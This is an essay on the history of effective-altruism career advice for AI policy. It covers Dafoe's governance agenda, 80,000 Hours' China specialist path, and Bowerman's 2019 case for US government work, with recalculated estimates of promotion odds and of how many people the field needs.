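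Dafoe (2018) published the questions in *AI Governance* on 27 August, fifteen days after the list of paths came out. This research agenda was the finished version of the draft Flynn had quoted. It kept the comparison with building a city and the first three clusters of research, but no longer had a separate policy cluster. Dafoe asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expected, with a big push, to develop superhuman abilities in strategically important areas within 6 to 24 months. Researchers had to work out what advice to give laboratories and governments before that happened.

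One part of the agenda shows how disentanglement was supposed to help other researchers. Garfinkel had wanted to know whether AI would advance steadily or in a sudden jump. Dafoe listed several ways a jump could happen, and illustrated two of them with a simple model in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs:

*progress = min(X, Y, Z)*

Suppose X is the quality of algorithms, Y is computing power and Z is data. If Y and Z are both 1 but X is 0, progress is 0. When someone finds a better algorithm and X rises to 1, progress jumps to 1, because X was the only missing input. Dafoe called this an unjammed bottleneck. If only Z is 1, the data are an "overhang", a reserve that has no effect until the other two inputs catch up. The model is far too simple to forecast anything, but it replaces a vague argument about suddenness with something an economist can try to measure, namely which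 inputs are scarce and which are in surplus.

Dafoe dealt with this issue first because a sudden, general advance would make much of the other work pointless. For example, studying the order in which capabilities might arrive would be of little use if they all arrived at once.

He warned that the agenda was long, dense and not authoritative, that it gave no guidance on what to work on first, and that new researchers might need several months to get up to speed. He suggested choosing questions that were important, tractable, neglected and suited to the researcher. A question was more likely to be tractable if the researcher could describe a clear way to study it, tackle it in isolation or reduce it to checkable facts. The agenda therefore made it much easier to begin research without an employer, but did little about the shortage of mentors and posts.

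### China specialists

Flynn had listed knowledge of China first among the kinds of expertise he wanted. In 2018, *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, by Todd and Tse, presented China expertise as a career in its own right. The article came out while 80,000 Hours was still preparing its list of priority paths. Dafoe thanked Brian Tse, among others, in his research agenda.

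They argued that China mattered to almost every problem 80,000 Hours cared about, especially AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, while few people in effective altruism knew much about it. The article's current version, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, notes that about 61,000 students at American colleges were learning Chinese in 2013, against 198,000 learning French. An early extract from Giving Compass confirms that the original included the main practical argument, which was that organisations working on these problems struggled to find people who understood both effective altruism and China, or who had contacts among Chinese experts.

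80,000 Hours thought it would be useful for 10 to 20 people to develop significant expertise over the next few years, which it defined as at least three years of studying the relevant topics or living in China. Its suggested breakdown totaled nine: four people for AI, two for biological risks, two for foreign relations and one for another area. To get there, it thought 30 or more people might seriously try the path and more than 100 might form a wider network. These were rough guesses, but they gave readers a better idea of how crowded the path could become than the advice on most other paths did.

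The path suited people interested in China who were better at the humanities than at quantitative work. 80,000 Hours expected those with strong quantitative and research skills to do more good by working directly on AI, biological risks or global priorities. Good first steps included a Schwarzman or Yenching scholarship, each a year of study at a leading Beijing university, or a job at a think tank or technology company. A full-time student could learn to converse in Chinese in 6 to 18 months, though formal written Chinese would take years. In the current version, 80,000 Hours also warns that a background in China, possibly even a visit, could rule a person out of some Western government jobs. Anyone who also wants a career in US national security would need to consider this before going.

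Jeffrey Ding's work at GovAI shows what such a specialist could do. In 2018 he published a report on China's AI strategy that included an index comparing countries' AI potential. He also ran a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on the subject. He was then able to lecture to policymakers in Washington.

80,000 Hours did not want its readers to promote effective altruism to the Chinese public, mainly because first impressions are hard to change. Its early publicity in Britain and the United States had left many people believing that it mostly recommended earning to give, long after it had stopped doing so. A mistake in China could be worse, because the government was wary of independent groups and might permanently blacklist an organisation.

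It was also easy to get the message wrong. The first Chinese translation of "effective altruism" implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology, and one translation of "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game. Much of the English material encouraged donations to charities in Africa, which was of little use in a country where foreign non-profits could not raise funds. 80,000 Hours preferred to build a few strong relationships with Chinese experts because it thought knowledge was the bottleneck. This is a persuasive case against mass publicity, and it resembles Flynn's argument about laws that are hard to repeal. However, the Chinese people most likely to join the work were those already involved with effective altruism in the West, which could leave the movement with a narrow view of China.

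### Departures from Brundage and Flynn

The biggest change was that by early 2019, 80,000 Hours presented policy jobs as the part of the field with the most room for more people. Brundage and Flynn had both seen long-term policy careers mainly as preparation for later. 80,000 Hours still shared Flynn's caution about what people should do in those jobs. Todd told newcomers to spend their first few years learning about the issues, meeting people and doing research, and not to push for particular proposals, because they could easily make things worse by accident.

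Brundage had recommended near-term AI policy to many people as a first step, but Todd considered it somewhat less important as training. He said that a significant amount of work on subjects such as self-driving cars was already under way, and that the field lacked work on much more powerful systems. He recommended general entry-level policy jobs instead, which did not have to involve AI.

Flynn had added operations and knowledge of China to Brundage's scheme, and less than a year later each was a priority path of its own. Readers who could not do strategy research now had more options than in September 2017.

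In its notes for 2018, 80,000 Hours also said that it now put more emphasis on entering a priority path directly than on first building flexible career capital. Someone choosing operations could apply for a job at once, while someone choosing AI policy would usually start with graduate school or a junior government post, much as Flynn had advised. 80,000 Hours now counted those steps as being on the path.

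## 2019: Bowerman's case for working on US AI policy

By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours thought that policy jobs had far more room for newcomers than strategy research did. In a January 2019 guide, Niel Bowerman, who later became chief executive of 80,000 Hours, argued that a significant number of people should build the expertise to work on US policy about the long-term effects of AI. The *EA Newsletter February 11, 2019* (2019) reported that 80,000 Hours counted this among its highest-priority careers.

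Bowerman's original article gave arguments for and against the path, according to the table of contents in the forum announcement, but his detailed reasoning survives only in the 80,000 Hours revision of 2023. Much of the revision's text is probably older. One footnote mentions a budget figure that has grown "since this article was first published", and another uses the median forecast from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, which was 122 years until machines could do every human job. The four arguments, the estimates and the preference for AI companies are therefore probably Bowerman's, though only the summary is certainly in his 2019 wording.

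### What the interviews could support

Bowerman talked to three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, and three congressional staffers. According to the 80,000 Hours announcement, he also consulted several people at universities and non-profits who had advised the government, research scientists at leading AI laboratories, and experts at foundations.

People like these can explain what a job involves, who has to agree before anything happens and what sort of person does well. They can't say how many people who enter government gain influence, because those who left early or stayed in junior posts were mostly not there to ask. They also disagreed about the pace of promotion. Some expected ambitious people on this path to reach influential posts much faster than usual, while others thought promotion generally took longer in government than elsewhere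 because government was less meritocratic.

Bowerman asked the mid-level and senior federal employees he interviewed for examples of their influence, and most could give one. Some said they had started programmes worth tens of millions of dollars, some that they had saved Americans hundreds of millions, and some that they had moved billions to a possibly better use. He could not check these stories, so he concluded only that such officials feel they can sometimes have a large positive influence.

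### The US government as a key actor

The first of his four arguments was that the US government would probably play a key role in how companies develop and use advanced AI. Governments tend to get involved when a technology changes society quickly, and AI has uses in almost every industry. The US armed forces also had a reason to take an interest, because they depend on having better technology than their rivals. Even if private companies built all of the AI, the government could still tax or subsidise them, regulate them, break them up or require them to put its contracts first.

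In the 2019 summary, Bowerman wrote that the government would be a key actor "whether directly or indirectly", a claim so broad that it could hardly turn out false. He added, more specifically, that AI developers might neglect safety to get ahead of one another, and that governments could either help cause such a race or prevent it. He thought good outcomes were more likely if more officials were thoughtful, understood AI and cared about its long-term effects.

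One difficulty with this argument is that government involvement could itself make a race worse, as Brundage had feared in 2017. Bowerman listed this among the ways his readers might do harm. The case for joining is strongest if the government will get involved whatever they do, because they would then affect only how well it acts. If its involvement depends partly on them, they could help start the race they hoped to prevent.

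The argument also depends on where the top AI companies are. A commenter on the announcement asked whether similar work in the European Union would be valuable for non-Americans. The reply was that it probably would be, but that few if any of the very top companies were in the EU apart from DeepMind, which would soon be outside it because of Brexit. British citizens might do better to work on British policy.

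### What one official can influence

Second, Bowerman argued that an individual could make a large difference inside this powerful institution. Elected officials have to be generalists, so they rely on specialists to help set priorities and carry out decisions. Federal employees told him that they had rarely been responsible for something remarkably good, but had more often stopped a policy that would have done unintended harm. He expected the same in AI policy, and thought this made it easier to have a positive influence.

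This is plausible, but such success is hard to verify because nobody sees what the abandoned policy would have done. It also requires officials to recognise harmful policies, and Flynn had argued in 2017 that nobody could yet tell whether many AI policies would be harmful. A specialist could more safely object to a proposal with an obvious technical mistake than to one with unclear strategic effects.

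Bowerman also estimated how much money officials oversee by dividing discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at each level of seniority. His text gives the total as $1.2 trillion, but the published results only match a total of $1.7 trillion, the figure a footnote gives for 2022. An editor probably updated the table in 2023 but not the text. If so, the original results would have been close to the lower set here.

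| Group | Approximate number | Budget per person, from $1.2 trillion | Budget per person as published, from $1.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $520,000 | $700,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $3.2 million | $4.6 million |
| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $100 million | $142 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $300 million | $425 million |

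Bowerman called this a very rough heuristic. It counts the same dollar once for the appointee, again for the senior civil servant below and again for junior staff. He guessed that it greatly overstated the influence of junior people and understated that of senior ones. Either set of figures supports his modest conclusion that some officials plausibly have a lot of influence.

Overseeing money is also different from deciding where it goes. Suppose a senior official who oversees $100 million a year can redirect 1% of it, or $1 million, to a use that does 10% more good. The gain is worth $100,000 a year of ordinary government spending. That is still a lot for one person, but a thousandth of the figure in the table.

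Bowerman compared this kind of influence with earning to give. Most people want more money, so well-paid jobs attract fierce competition, but few people have a personal reason to want control of a government budget. He therefore expected a government job to bring more dollars of influence than an equally competitive job in business, even after accounting for donors' greater freedom in how they spend. This is a reasonable guess, though people also compete for senior government posts because of the power and status. Budgets may matter less for AI policy, since some of the most important actions, such as negotiating an agreement on safety, would cost the government very little.

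### The chance of reaching the top

Bowerman next estimated a newcomer's chance of reaching the Senior Executive Service (SES), the layer of about 7,000 senior posts just below the political appointees. His simple model assumes that only federal employees in Washington are promoted into it. The average employee there would then spend 6% of their career in the SES, because Bowerman estimated that the SES makes up 6% of the Washington workforce.

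His own headcounts give a figure much lower than 6%. Dividing 7,000 by 370,000 gives 1.9%, and counting all 12,000 senior civil servants and political appointees gives 3.2%. Reaching 6% would require a workforce of about 117,000 with the smaller number of posts, or 200,000 with the larger. He may have left out clerical staff or other groups who are rarely promoted that far, but the guide gives no workforce figure that excludes them.

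Bowerman then reasoned that the typical reader had a better than 6% chance of entering the SES at some point, partly because nobody spends a whole career there. This step is sound. If members stay for only a few years each, more people pass through than the average share of time suggests:

*chance of reaching the SES = average share of a career spent in it × length of a career ÷ years a member spends in it*

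For a career of 30 years, the results are as follows.

| Basis for the average share | Average share of a career | Chance if members stay 5 years | Chance if members stay 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 SES posts | 1.9% | 11% | 6% |
| 12,000 SES and political posts | 3.2% | 19% | 10% |
| Bowerman's figure | 6% | 36% | 18% |

The corrected chance is therefore between 6% and 19% for someone who stays in Washington for a full career. It would be lower across everyone who joins, because many people leave early, and the model also excludes senior officials from outside the civil service. The mistake matters less than it seems to, because the 10% that Bowerman used in his next estimate is within the corrected range.

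He thought graduates of the best law and policy schools had better odds than average, but he based this on what people in Washington believed and had collected no data. 80,000 Hours had earlier estimated that between one in twelve and one in eight Harvard and Yale law graduates who tried to get elected to Congress succeeded. That suggests some groups have a large advantage in politics, but it is indirect evidence about promotion in the civil service.

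### A shortage of expertise, and room for 200 people

Bowerman's third argument was that the government lacked people who understood AI. Senior staff in governments and AI laboratories told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to find qualified people, and speakers complained about the shortage at every conference on national security and technology that its staff attended. He admitted that much of the demand was probably for machine learning engineers. He had weaker evidence that agencies wanted policy specialists with technical knowledge, and wrote only that they seemed to be in demand.

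Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, described the gap from industry's side two weeks after the guide came out. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, he said that companies usually sent policymakers a lobbyist or former politician who did not know the technology well, while their technical staff did not know how Washington worked. Clark spent perhaps half his time explaining AI to policymakers, who seldom heard a coherent technical account of the next four or five years. His experience confirms that policymakers needed people who could explain the technology, and shows that someone working at a company can meet part of that need.

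Bowerman argued that government was a neglected place to work even within this small field. He said that safety problems received little attention for their size, that policy had received less attention than technical research, and that fewer people worked on AI policy in key governments than in the top AI companies.

He then estimated how many more people the government could use. He thought at least 20 senior offices were likely to be involved with advanced AI, so he wanted at least 20 senior people who understood it. If each entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, it takes 200 entrants to produce 20 senior officials. The 2019 summary's claim that there was room for hundreds of people is based on this estimate.

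The answer depends heavily on the chance of success. It also changes if some of the people who reach senior posts work in offices unrelated to AI, which is quite likely in such a large government.

| Chance of reaching a senior post | Entrants needed for 20 senior people | Entrants needed if only half of them work in a relevant office |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 400 | 800 |
| 10% | 200 | 400 |
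| 20% | 100 | 200 |

The estimate counts people who reach a senior post at any time in their careers. If the aim is to have 20 of them in post when an important decision comes, it is better to use the average share of a career spent in a senior post than the chance of promotion. At the corrected shares of 1.9% and 3.2%, that would take a steady workforce of about 1,060 or 620 people. The numbers would be lower for readers with better prospects than average, and junior officials can sometimes help too. "Hundreds" is still a sensible order of magnitude, but 200 is near the low end.

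Bowerman pointed out that this sort of calculation ignores what people could have done elsewhere, and that each additional specialist adds less than the one before. At some point the path would stop being one of the best options for the next person, but he thought that point was a long way off. He also wanted a separate academic field of dozens or perhaps hundreds of researchers, like those studying nuclear weapons and biosecurity.

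### Government as a good default career

The fourth argument was that policy work offers fallback options. If AI turned out to matter less than Bowerman expected, an official could work on pandemics or on reducing the risk of war between great powers. Officials also learn to manage people and analyse real problems. Influential policy posts look good to later employers, although top consulting firms often carry more prestige at entry level.

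This flexibility makes the career less of a gamble, but senior officials have to know about many subjects, so people who want promotion will probably spend most of their time on things other than AI. Bowerman listed this as an argument against the path, along with the fact that some of the skills are of little use outside government. He replied that learning to write policy and get things done in a large bureaucracy would be more relevant to AI than it might seem. That is true for people who eventually get an AI post, but the others will have had ordinary government careers, which they could presumably have chosen without any special argument about AI.

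### Why most entrants would achieve little

Bowerman was frank about the likely result. In the 2019 summary he called the path high-risk and high-reward, and in the longer text he judged that the median person working on AI policy would have little social impact. A large impact depended on six conditions. Three were about the person, who had to be in the right place at the right time, have the foresight to act correctly and have developed the right expertise. The other three were about the world:

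- AI had to have major potential benefits or harms.
- The problem of coordinating the people who develop it had to be solvable, but not so easy that it would solve itself.
- There had to be moments when decisions set a course that was hard to change, or similar effects that made early choices count.

He still recommended the path for its expected value, much as Flynn had recommended trying for senior government posts despite the long odds.

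Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six conditions has an independent 50% chance of being met. An entrant would then meet all six one time in 64, so about three of 200 entrants would succeed on average. But the three conditions about the world are the same for everybody. Seven times out of eight, at least one of them fails and none of the 200 achieves much. In the remaining case, about 25 do. Recruiting more people therefore makes up for bad luck in individual careers, but it doesn't help if the theory behind the advice is wrong. The movement, which was sending many people down one path, shared that risk with each entrant.

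Being in the right place was difficult because nobody knew which part of the government would make the decisions. An official would have to guess which agency would win disputes over who was in charge, and move there well in advance. Bowerman suggested becoming someone whom colleagues ask for advice, so that the official would be consulted wherever the decision was made. People could also rise through a university or think tank and become political appointees, but few could expect to succeed. In *The US AI policy landscape*, the guide's November 2025 successor, 80,000 Hours still thought it hard to predict when and where the key decisions would be made.

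More fundamentally, Bowerman did not know how far caring about the long-term effects of AI would lead someone to make better decisions than a typical talented official. If it made no difference, the whole case would rest on technical knowledge, which the government could get by hiring AI experts with no interest in effective altruism.

### Critical junctures

Bowerman borrowed the term "critical juncture" from political science for a moment when a decision sets a course that is hard to reverse later. Garfinkel, who had helped Flynn in 2017, suggested four ways that AI might create one:

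- Tension over AI could contribute to a war that did irreversible damage.
- There could be a brief opportunity to set up a better-coordinated international order.
- AI could make some political institutions permanent, most worryingly a totalitarian state.
- The winner of a race to develop AI could gain great influence over later decisions, such as how to use other powerful technologies.

None of these has to happen. People might adopt AI so gradually that no single moment matters much, and early advantages can fade. Bowerman's example was the industrial revolution, which gave some Western countries an economic and military lead that lasted a couple of centuries but was now shrinking. Even if the industrial revolution was a critical juncture, he doubted that a smart, motivated person living through it could have known how to make it go better in the long run.

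Bowerman thought critical junctures were most plausible if developers reached general AI suddenly or unexpectedly. He suggested that readers might want to focus on such scenarios, though not all of them should, since so few people were working on the subject. This focus runs into the same difficulty as in Brundage's guide, because most new entrants would still be in junior posts when a sudden advance came. Slow progress gives them time to rise, but on Bowerman's reasoning it also makes a decisive moment less likely. The path works best if progress is slow enough for people to be promoted but fast enough for their decisions to matter.

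In the same podcast as Clark, Brundage, by then at OpenAI, called the distinction between short-term and long-term AI policy "super overblown" and admitted that his guide for 80,000 Hours had helped to spread it. He thought the distinction came from overconfident views that AI would be unimportant until it was suddenly a huge deal, and that the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual change. He expected the same organisations to be involved throughout, and thought they might use the same measures, such as building links between laboratories or managing computing power.

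If Brundage was right, there might never be a single moment for officials to prepare for, but their ordinary work on current systems would be more valuable. Bowerman's advice is compatible with this view. He advised people to look for policy areas where early decisions would shape later ones, and to notice these effects before they became obvious, since by then it is often too late. His examples included foreign investment in AI start-ups, visas for AI researchers and government spending on research, all of which officials already dealt with.

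### Whether countries could agree

One government alone cannot stop a race between countries, and Bowerman acknowledged that humanity had a poor record on such international problems. Governments had discussed limits on carbon emissions for about three decades and had produced the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, but only a handful of countries had legally binding targets and global emissions were still rising.

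His example of success was the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989. Countries cut their emissions of the gases that damage the ozone layer, and the hole over the Antarctic was slowly shrinking. But those gases mattered much less to the economy than fossil fuels do, and replacing them was far cheaper. AI resembles fossil fuels in that a country or company that gives up a lead could lose a great deal.

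Bowerman had two reasons to be more hopeful about AI than about climate change. Almost every country emits carbon, but only a few governments and companies might be able to afford the most advanced AI, and a small group can reach agreement more easily. AI's dangers might also arrive sooner than those of climate change, or be worse, which would give everyone a stronger reason to act. But the security researcher Ben Buchanan pointed out to him that a country that stops racing also has to convince its rivals that it has stopped, and the history of international security is full of misunderstandings.

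Bowerman replied to pessimists that an extra official achieves nothing if agreement is impossible and isn't needed if agreement is easy. The work is therefore most valuable when the problem is just hard enough for one more contribution to make a difference. This is logically correct, but it doesn't show that AI is such a problem. It shows only that failure on climate change doesn't prove the work is useless.

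### Starting at an AI company instead

The most surprising objection was that many readers would do better to begin elsewhere. Bowerman generally recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over an equally senior one in Washington. The 2023 list of companies was Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel and OpenAI. He gave five reasons:

- In the near term, the companies would probably matter more to AI's development than the government would.
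- They had fewer senior people, so each one probably had more influence.
- Moving from a company into government would probably be fairly easy.
- Staff were less likely to have to work on unimportant subjects in order to get promoted.
- They would learn more about AI than they could almost anywhere else.

This is in tension with the third argument for government, that officials working on AI were more neglected than policy staff at the companies, because an extra person usually does more good in the more neglected place. Both arguments can hold if they apply to different stages of a career, with people learning about AI at a company and then taking that knowledge to the government, where it is scarcer. Bowerman suggested the same when he noted that his reasons did not rule out a later move, for instance if the government took a more active role.

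Bowerman did not discuss some weaknesses of the plan. He gave no figures on how many people had moved from AI companies into government, and company employees may earn far more than equally senior government staff, which makes it harder to leave. Former employees might also keep some loyalty to the companies they would have to regulate. Brundage left OpenAI partly because he wanted to be less biased. A reader with offers from both a company and the government would also have to consider how long the government could wait for expertise, since someone who spends five years at a company is not advancing in a government career during that time.

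### Government involvement in June 2026

When Bowerman wrote the guide, he was predicting that the US government would play a central role in AI, and he had seen little sign of governments engaging with speculative long-term risks. The events of June 2026 are a good test of that prediction. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that led to a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

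Ten days later the government told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for all its customers. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

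OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the progressive Center for American Progress argued that no single step amounted to licensing but that together they did. A writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

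Bowerman's first argument held up well. He expected the government to matter "directly or indirectly", and within seven and a half years it was using export controls to decide when companies could release their most powerful systems. His examples of government powers did not include export controls, although the 2023 revision names the export-control bureau as an agency to watch.

The episode gives less support to his second argument, that individuals can have influence. The public record does not show what part, if any, specialists in the civil service played. By Conner's account, the government acted within weeks and without explicit authority from Congress, so an expert on a congressional committee would have been poorly placed to influence the decision. Someone who took a junior post after reading the guide in 2019 would have had seven years to prepare, and few people reach the SES that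 fast.

Knowledgeable officials still had plenty to do. Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objected to the secrecy and to the lack of limits on the president's power, and wanted clear rules, disclosure and court review. Understanding the models helps officials write such rules.

The dispute also casts doubt on one of Bowerman's reasons for starting at an AI company. Conner reports that the Pentagon had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February 2026, and that the administration was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Working on policy at Anthropic might therefore not be an easy way into that administration. Bowerman had warned of a similar problem for political appointees, whose work for one party can make it harder to serve under the other.

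## 2019: the routes and credentials recommended for US government work

Bowerman expected senior officials to have the most influence over US policy on advanced AI, so his practical advice started with their posts and worked back to a first job. This advice, like his arguments, survives mainly in the 2023 revision by 80,000 Hours, but a podcast and some forum posts from 2019 confirm that parts of the advice were in the original.

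### Political appointments first, then the SES

Bowerman told readers to aim for political appointments first and the Senior Executive Service (SES) second. The president, the vice president and the heads of agencies choose the appointees, who often come from industry, universities, think tanks or the armed forces. Members of the SES have more often risen within government. They connect the appointees with the rest of the civil service, though appointees can hold up to a tenth of SES posts.

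He thought appointees would probably have the most influence over AI policy. SES members could also have a lot of influence, and their experience might lead to an appointment. Very few of the roughly 4,000 appointments had anything to do with AI.

Political appointees usually leave with the administration that chose them, while career officials can stay. Bowerman suggested working as an apolitical civil servant and taking a political role only when a very senior one came up. This protects a career when the government changes, but staying neutral is also a disadvantage because administrations often reward people who helped them win.

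He preferred congressional committee jobs to jobs with individual members, because committee staff generally have more influence on legislation. Committee jobs are also harder to get, so he suggested that people without much experience start in a member's office.

### Which offices the guide named

No copy dated 2019 includes Bowerman's list of offices. The 2023 list has 16 congressional committees and more than 20 agencies and offices, some of them newer than the original guide. For example, the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office both date from 2022. The entries most likely to have been on the 2019 list are the National Security Council, the White House science office and the research agencies DARPA and IARPA, all of which Brundage had named in 2017.

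The evidence about which field Bowerman favoured is firmer. On the 2019 80,000 Hours podcast, Jack Clark of OpenAI said the guide might underestimate the value of expertise in defence and intelligence. Agencies in those fields had underinvested in technology for years and were hurrying to catch up, so Clark saw many openings for people who would argue for safety and coordination. He wanted more people to consider this work even if it conflicted with their personal values. Bowerman largely agreed, saying that in the United States "a lot of the ballgame" was in national security. In Britain, where the Ministry of Defence had less power, he thought it more reasonable to specialise in technology policy elsewhere in government.

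He did not recommend joining the armed forces to get there, because recruits would have many ranks to climb and would at first spend all their time on work unrelated to AI. But people who had already served could use that experience to get other national security jobs.

### Seven routes in

80,000 Hours ranked seven ways to start, and called the order highly uncertain because so much depended on the person and the vacancy.

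| Rank | Route | Main reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy or machine learning research at a leading AI company | People can build up skills before moving into government |
| 2 | A fellowship that comes with a government job | It provides experience, training, mentors and contacts |
| 3 | A postgraduate course with time to work on policy for advanced AI | Students learn the main concepts and do original research |
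| 4 | A think tank, mostly in Washington | Staff work directly on AI policy, though the jobs are very competitive |
| 5 | An internship or staff job in Congress, leading to a committee | Staff learn more and make better contacts than in a graduate-entry federal job |
| 6 | A prestigious master's or law degree, then a federal job | Graduates enter at a higher level |
| 7 | Contract work for a research agency such as DARPA or IARPA | Contractors often become programme managers, who may run projects worth over $10 million a year |

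The sixth route, getting a degree, lets people start above entry level in the federal government. Bowerman did not generally recommend entry-level jobs in the executive branch because it is very hard to rise from that level.

Many fellowships also required an advanced degree, and 80,000 Hours recommended congressional internships mainly during or after a master's. Graduate school was therefore the first step for most new graduates, however low it ranked. Michelle Hutchinson, then head of advising at 80,000 Hours, said much the same on the podcast and suggested Georgetown, partly because students there could meet people in Washington while they studied.

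Bowerman recommended three fellowships in that conversation, so at least these recommendations date from 2019. Brundage's guide had already included two of the fellowships, the Presidential Management Fellowship and the AAAS fellowship. The third, TechCongress, was for people with about three to five years' experience in large technology companies.

Clark disagreed with putting the companies first. Asked to compare OpenAI with the government, he said he would, "somewhat self-destructively", mostly send people to the government. He thought OpenAI's staff already largely agreed on the big decisions, whereas the government knew little about AI and had no settled view. He also thought hundreds more informed officials would make his own team more effective. His advice went against his interest as a recruiter, which makes it more credible. Bowerman agreed that many more people should go into government,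 but the revised guide still puts the companies first.

Officials whom Bowerman interviewed also suggested a strategy that could apply on any route. It was to find someone who was rising quickly and might become the most senior official in the reader's field, win that person's trust, and become indispensable to them. They thought this could bring more influence, faster, than almost anything else. The interviews may overstate its value, because Bowerman was less likely to hear from people whose mentors had lost an election or a bureaucratic fight.

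### Why credentials counted

Washington's policy world is so large that people often have to judge strangers quickly. Bowerman thought this was why it relied so heavily on conventional credentials. An official deciding whether to trust a contact's colleague may know only that person's job title and university.

His first suggestion for a degree was law at Yale or Harvard, or possibly at another of the top six law schools. He also listed security studies, public policy or international relations at a top-six policy school, and machine learning at a top-ten computer science department. He was unsure how to rank machine learning, but thought it especially good for people who were not confident that they wanted to work in policy.

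He based his claim that Yale and Harvard law graduates did better in government on "perceived wisdom" in Washington, not data. One person told him that when officials learned someone had been to Yale Law School, they sometimes joked awkwardly that the graduate would probably be their boss one day.

80,000 Hours estimated that Yale and Harvard law graduates were about three to five times as likely to be elected to Congress as congressional staffers, whose chances it put at perhaps one in forty. But these law schools choose ambitious, able and often well-connected students, who might have done nearly as well with another degree. Georgetown and Texas graduates had odds not much worse, so the difference between a very good law school and the most famous ones may be small.

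Clark thought a think tank affiliation was an easier credential to get than an impressive doctorate or job title, and could also get a newcomer into meetings. Many of his own policy contacts had come through his newsletter. Bowerman knew of no good newsletter on AI policy for a Washington audience and encouraged someone to start one, though he warned that it would take about a day a week.

### Personal conditions

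Anyone following the advice would probably have to live in Washington and accept much lower pay than in a comparable corporate job. Senior staff often worked very long hours, and people who wanted to advance quickly often worked up to 80 a week. People in these jobs would also have to follow convention, and 80,000 Hours told readers unwilling to wear a suit every day that this might not be the career for them.

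Many national security jobs required a security clearance. Recreational drug use in the previous five years, dual citizenship or many close friends abroad could make a clearance harder to get, particularly if the friends were citizens of a hostile country. 80,000 Hours advised readers to keep ten years of records of their addresses and foreign travel, along with the name of someone who could confirm each address. Men also needed to have registered for the military draft to be eligible for some posts, including the AAAS fellowship.

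The work could be frustrating. Officials sometimes had to carry out plans they disagreed with, and on small teams they covered subjects they knew little about. Bowerman heard of people with a scientific background who became responsible for important issues outside their field because colleagues assumed they knew the most about anything technical. A generalist who learned quickly and could explain technical matters in plain language would probably do better than a narrow expert.

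### Citizenship, and whether Europeans should do the same

In the original summary, 80,000 Hours told non-Americans that some of the best long-term US posts "won't be open to you". The 2023 revision says these posts may be much harder for them to get, and adds that some readers might become citizens. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says most federal roles still require US citizenship.

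The forum reply about similar work in the European Union had been encouraging but brief. Stefan Torges's *How Europe might matter for AI governance* gave a fuller argument. Besides the closed US posts, it pointed to the limited number of policy jobs that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI would have. The EU was the world's second-largest economy, and Britain, France and Germany still had a lot of influence in international bodies, so Europe might matter in ways that were hard to foresee.

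*AI policy careers in the EU* (Langosco, 2019) adapted the parts of Bowerman's guide on where to aim and how to get in, using conversations with people who worked in European institutions. The EU had power over trade, competition and product standards, and companies elsewhere often followed its rules. National governments still controlled defence and most foreign policy, so Brussels was a poor choice for someone mainly worried about a military race.

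Langosco's interviewees recommended aiming one level below the top. Ministers and senior officials have more information than they can absorb and often understand complex subjects only superficially, while two or three relatively junior officers at the European Commission might draft a law. Bowerman's interviews had led him to aim for the highest posts he could identify. The two views are compatible if the top people choose the goals and their subordinates decide the details, but the subordinate jobs give a newcomer a much better chance of being useful early.

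Commission staff had little say in where they were promoted, and several people warned that a new recruit could spend years on something like fisheries. Langosco tentatively preferred starting in a national government, because it was easier to move from there to Brussels than the reverse.

### CSET: between research and practice

Helen Toner, an Australian, found another way around the citizenship problem by working at a think tank. In 2019 she was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had recently been set up at Georgetown University. In a July interview, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), she said she was applying for permanent residence and hoped to become a citizen, which she would need to do before she could get the clearances relevant to her work. She expected her nine months studying AI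 in Beijing to be a bigger obstacle than her nationality.

CSET started with the help of $55 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation's largest grant up to then. Toner attributed the successful start to officials' demand for reliable information about AI, Georgetown's good reputation in security studies, and the centre's well-connected director, Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence research agency IARPA.

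CSET aimed mainly to influence policy through research and to train people who could go on to government jobs. Its analysts worked for several months at a time on topics that officials had said would be useful, and a data science team collected public information such as research papers and job advertisements. The centre also answered shorter questions from particular agencies.

Toner thought CSET could help a great deal, mostly by working out the details of policy options, which policymakers had too little time to do, rather than through brilliant new ideas. For example, one fellow was studying specific changes to visa and permanent residence rules that would help the United States attract AI researchers. CSET had also advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop technical standards for the safety and reliability of AI systems, and a national facility for testing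 them.

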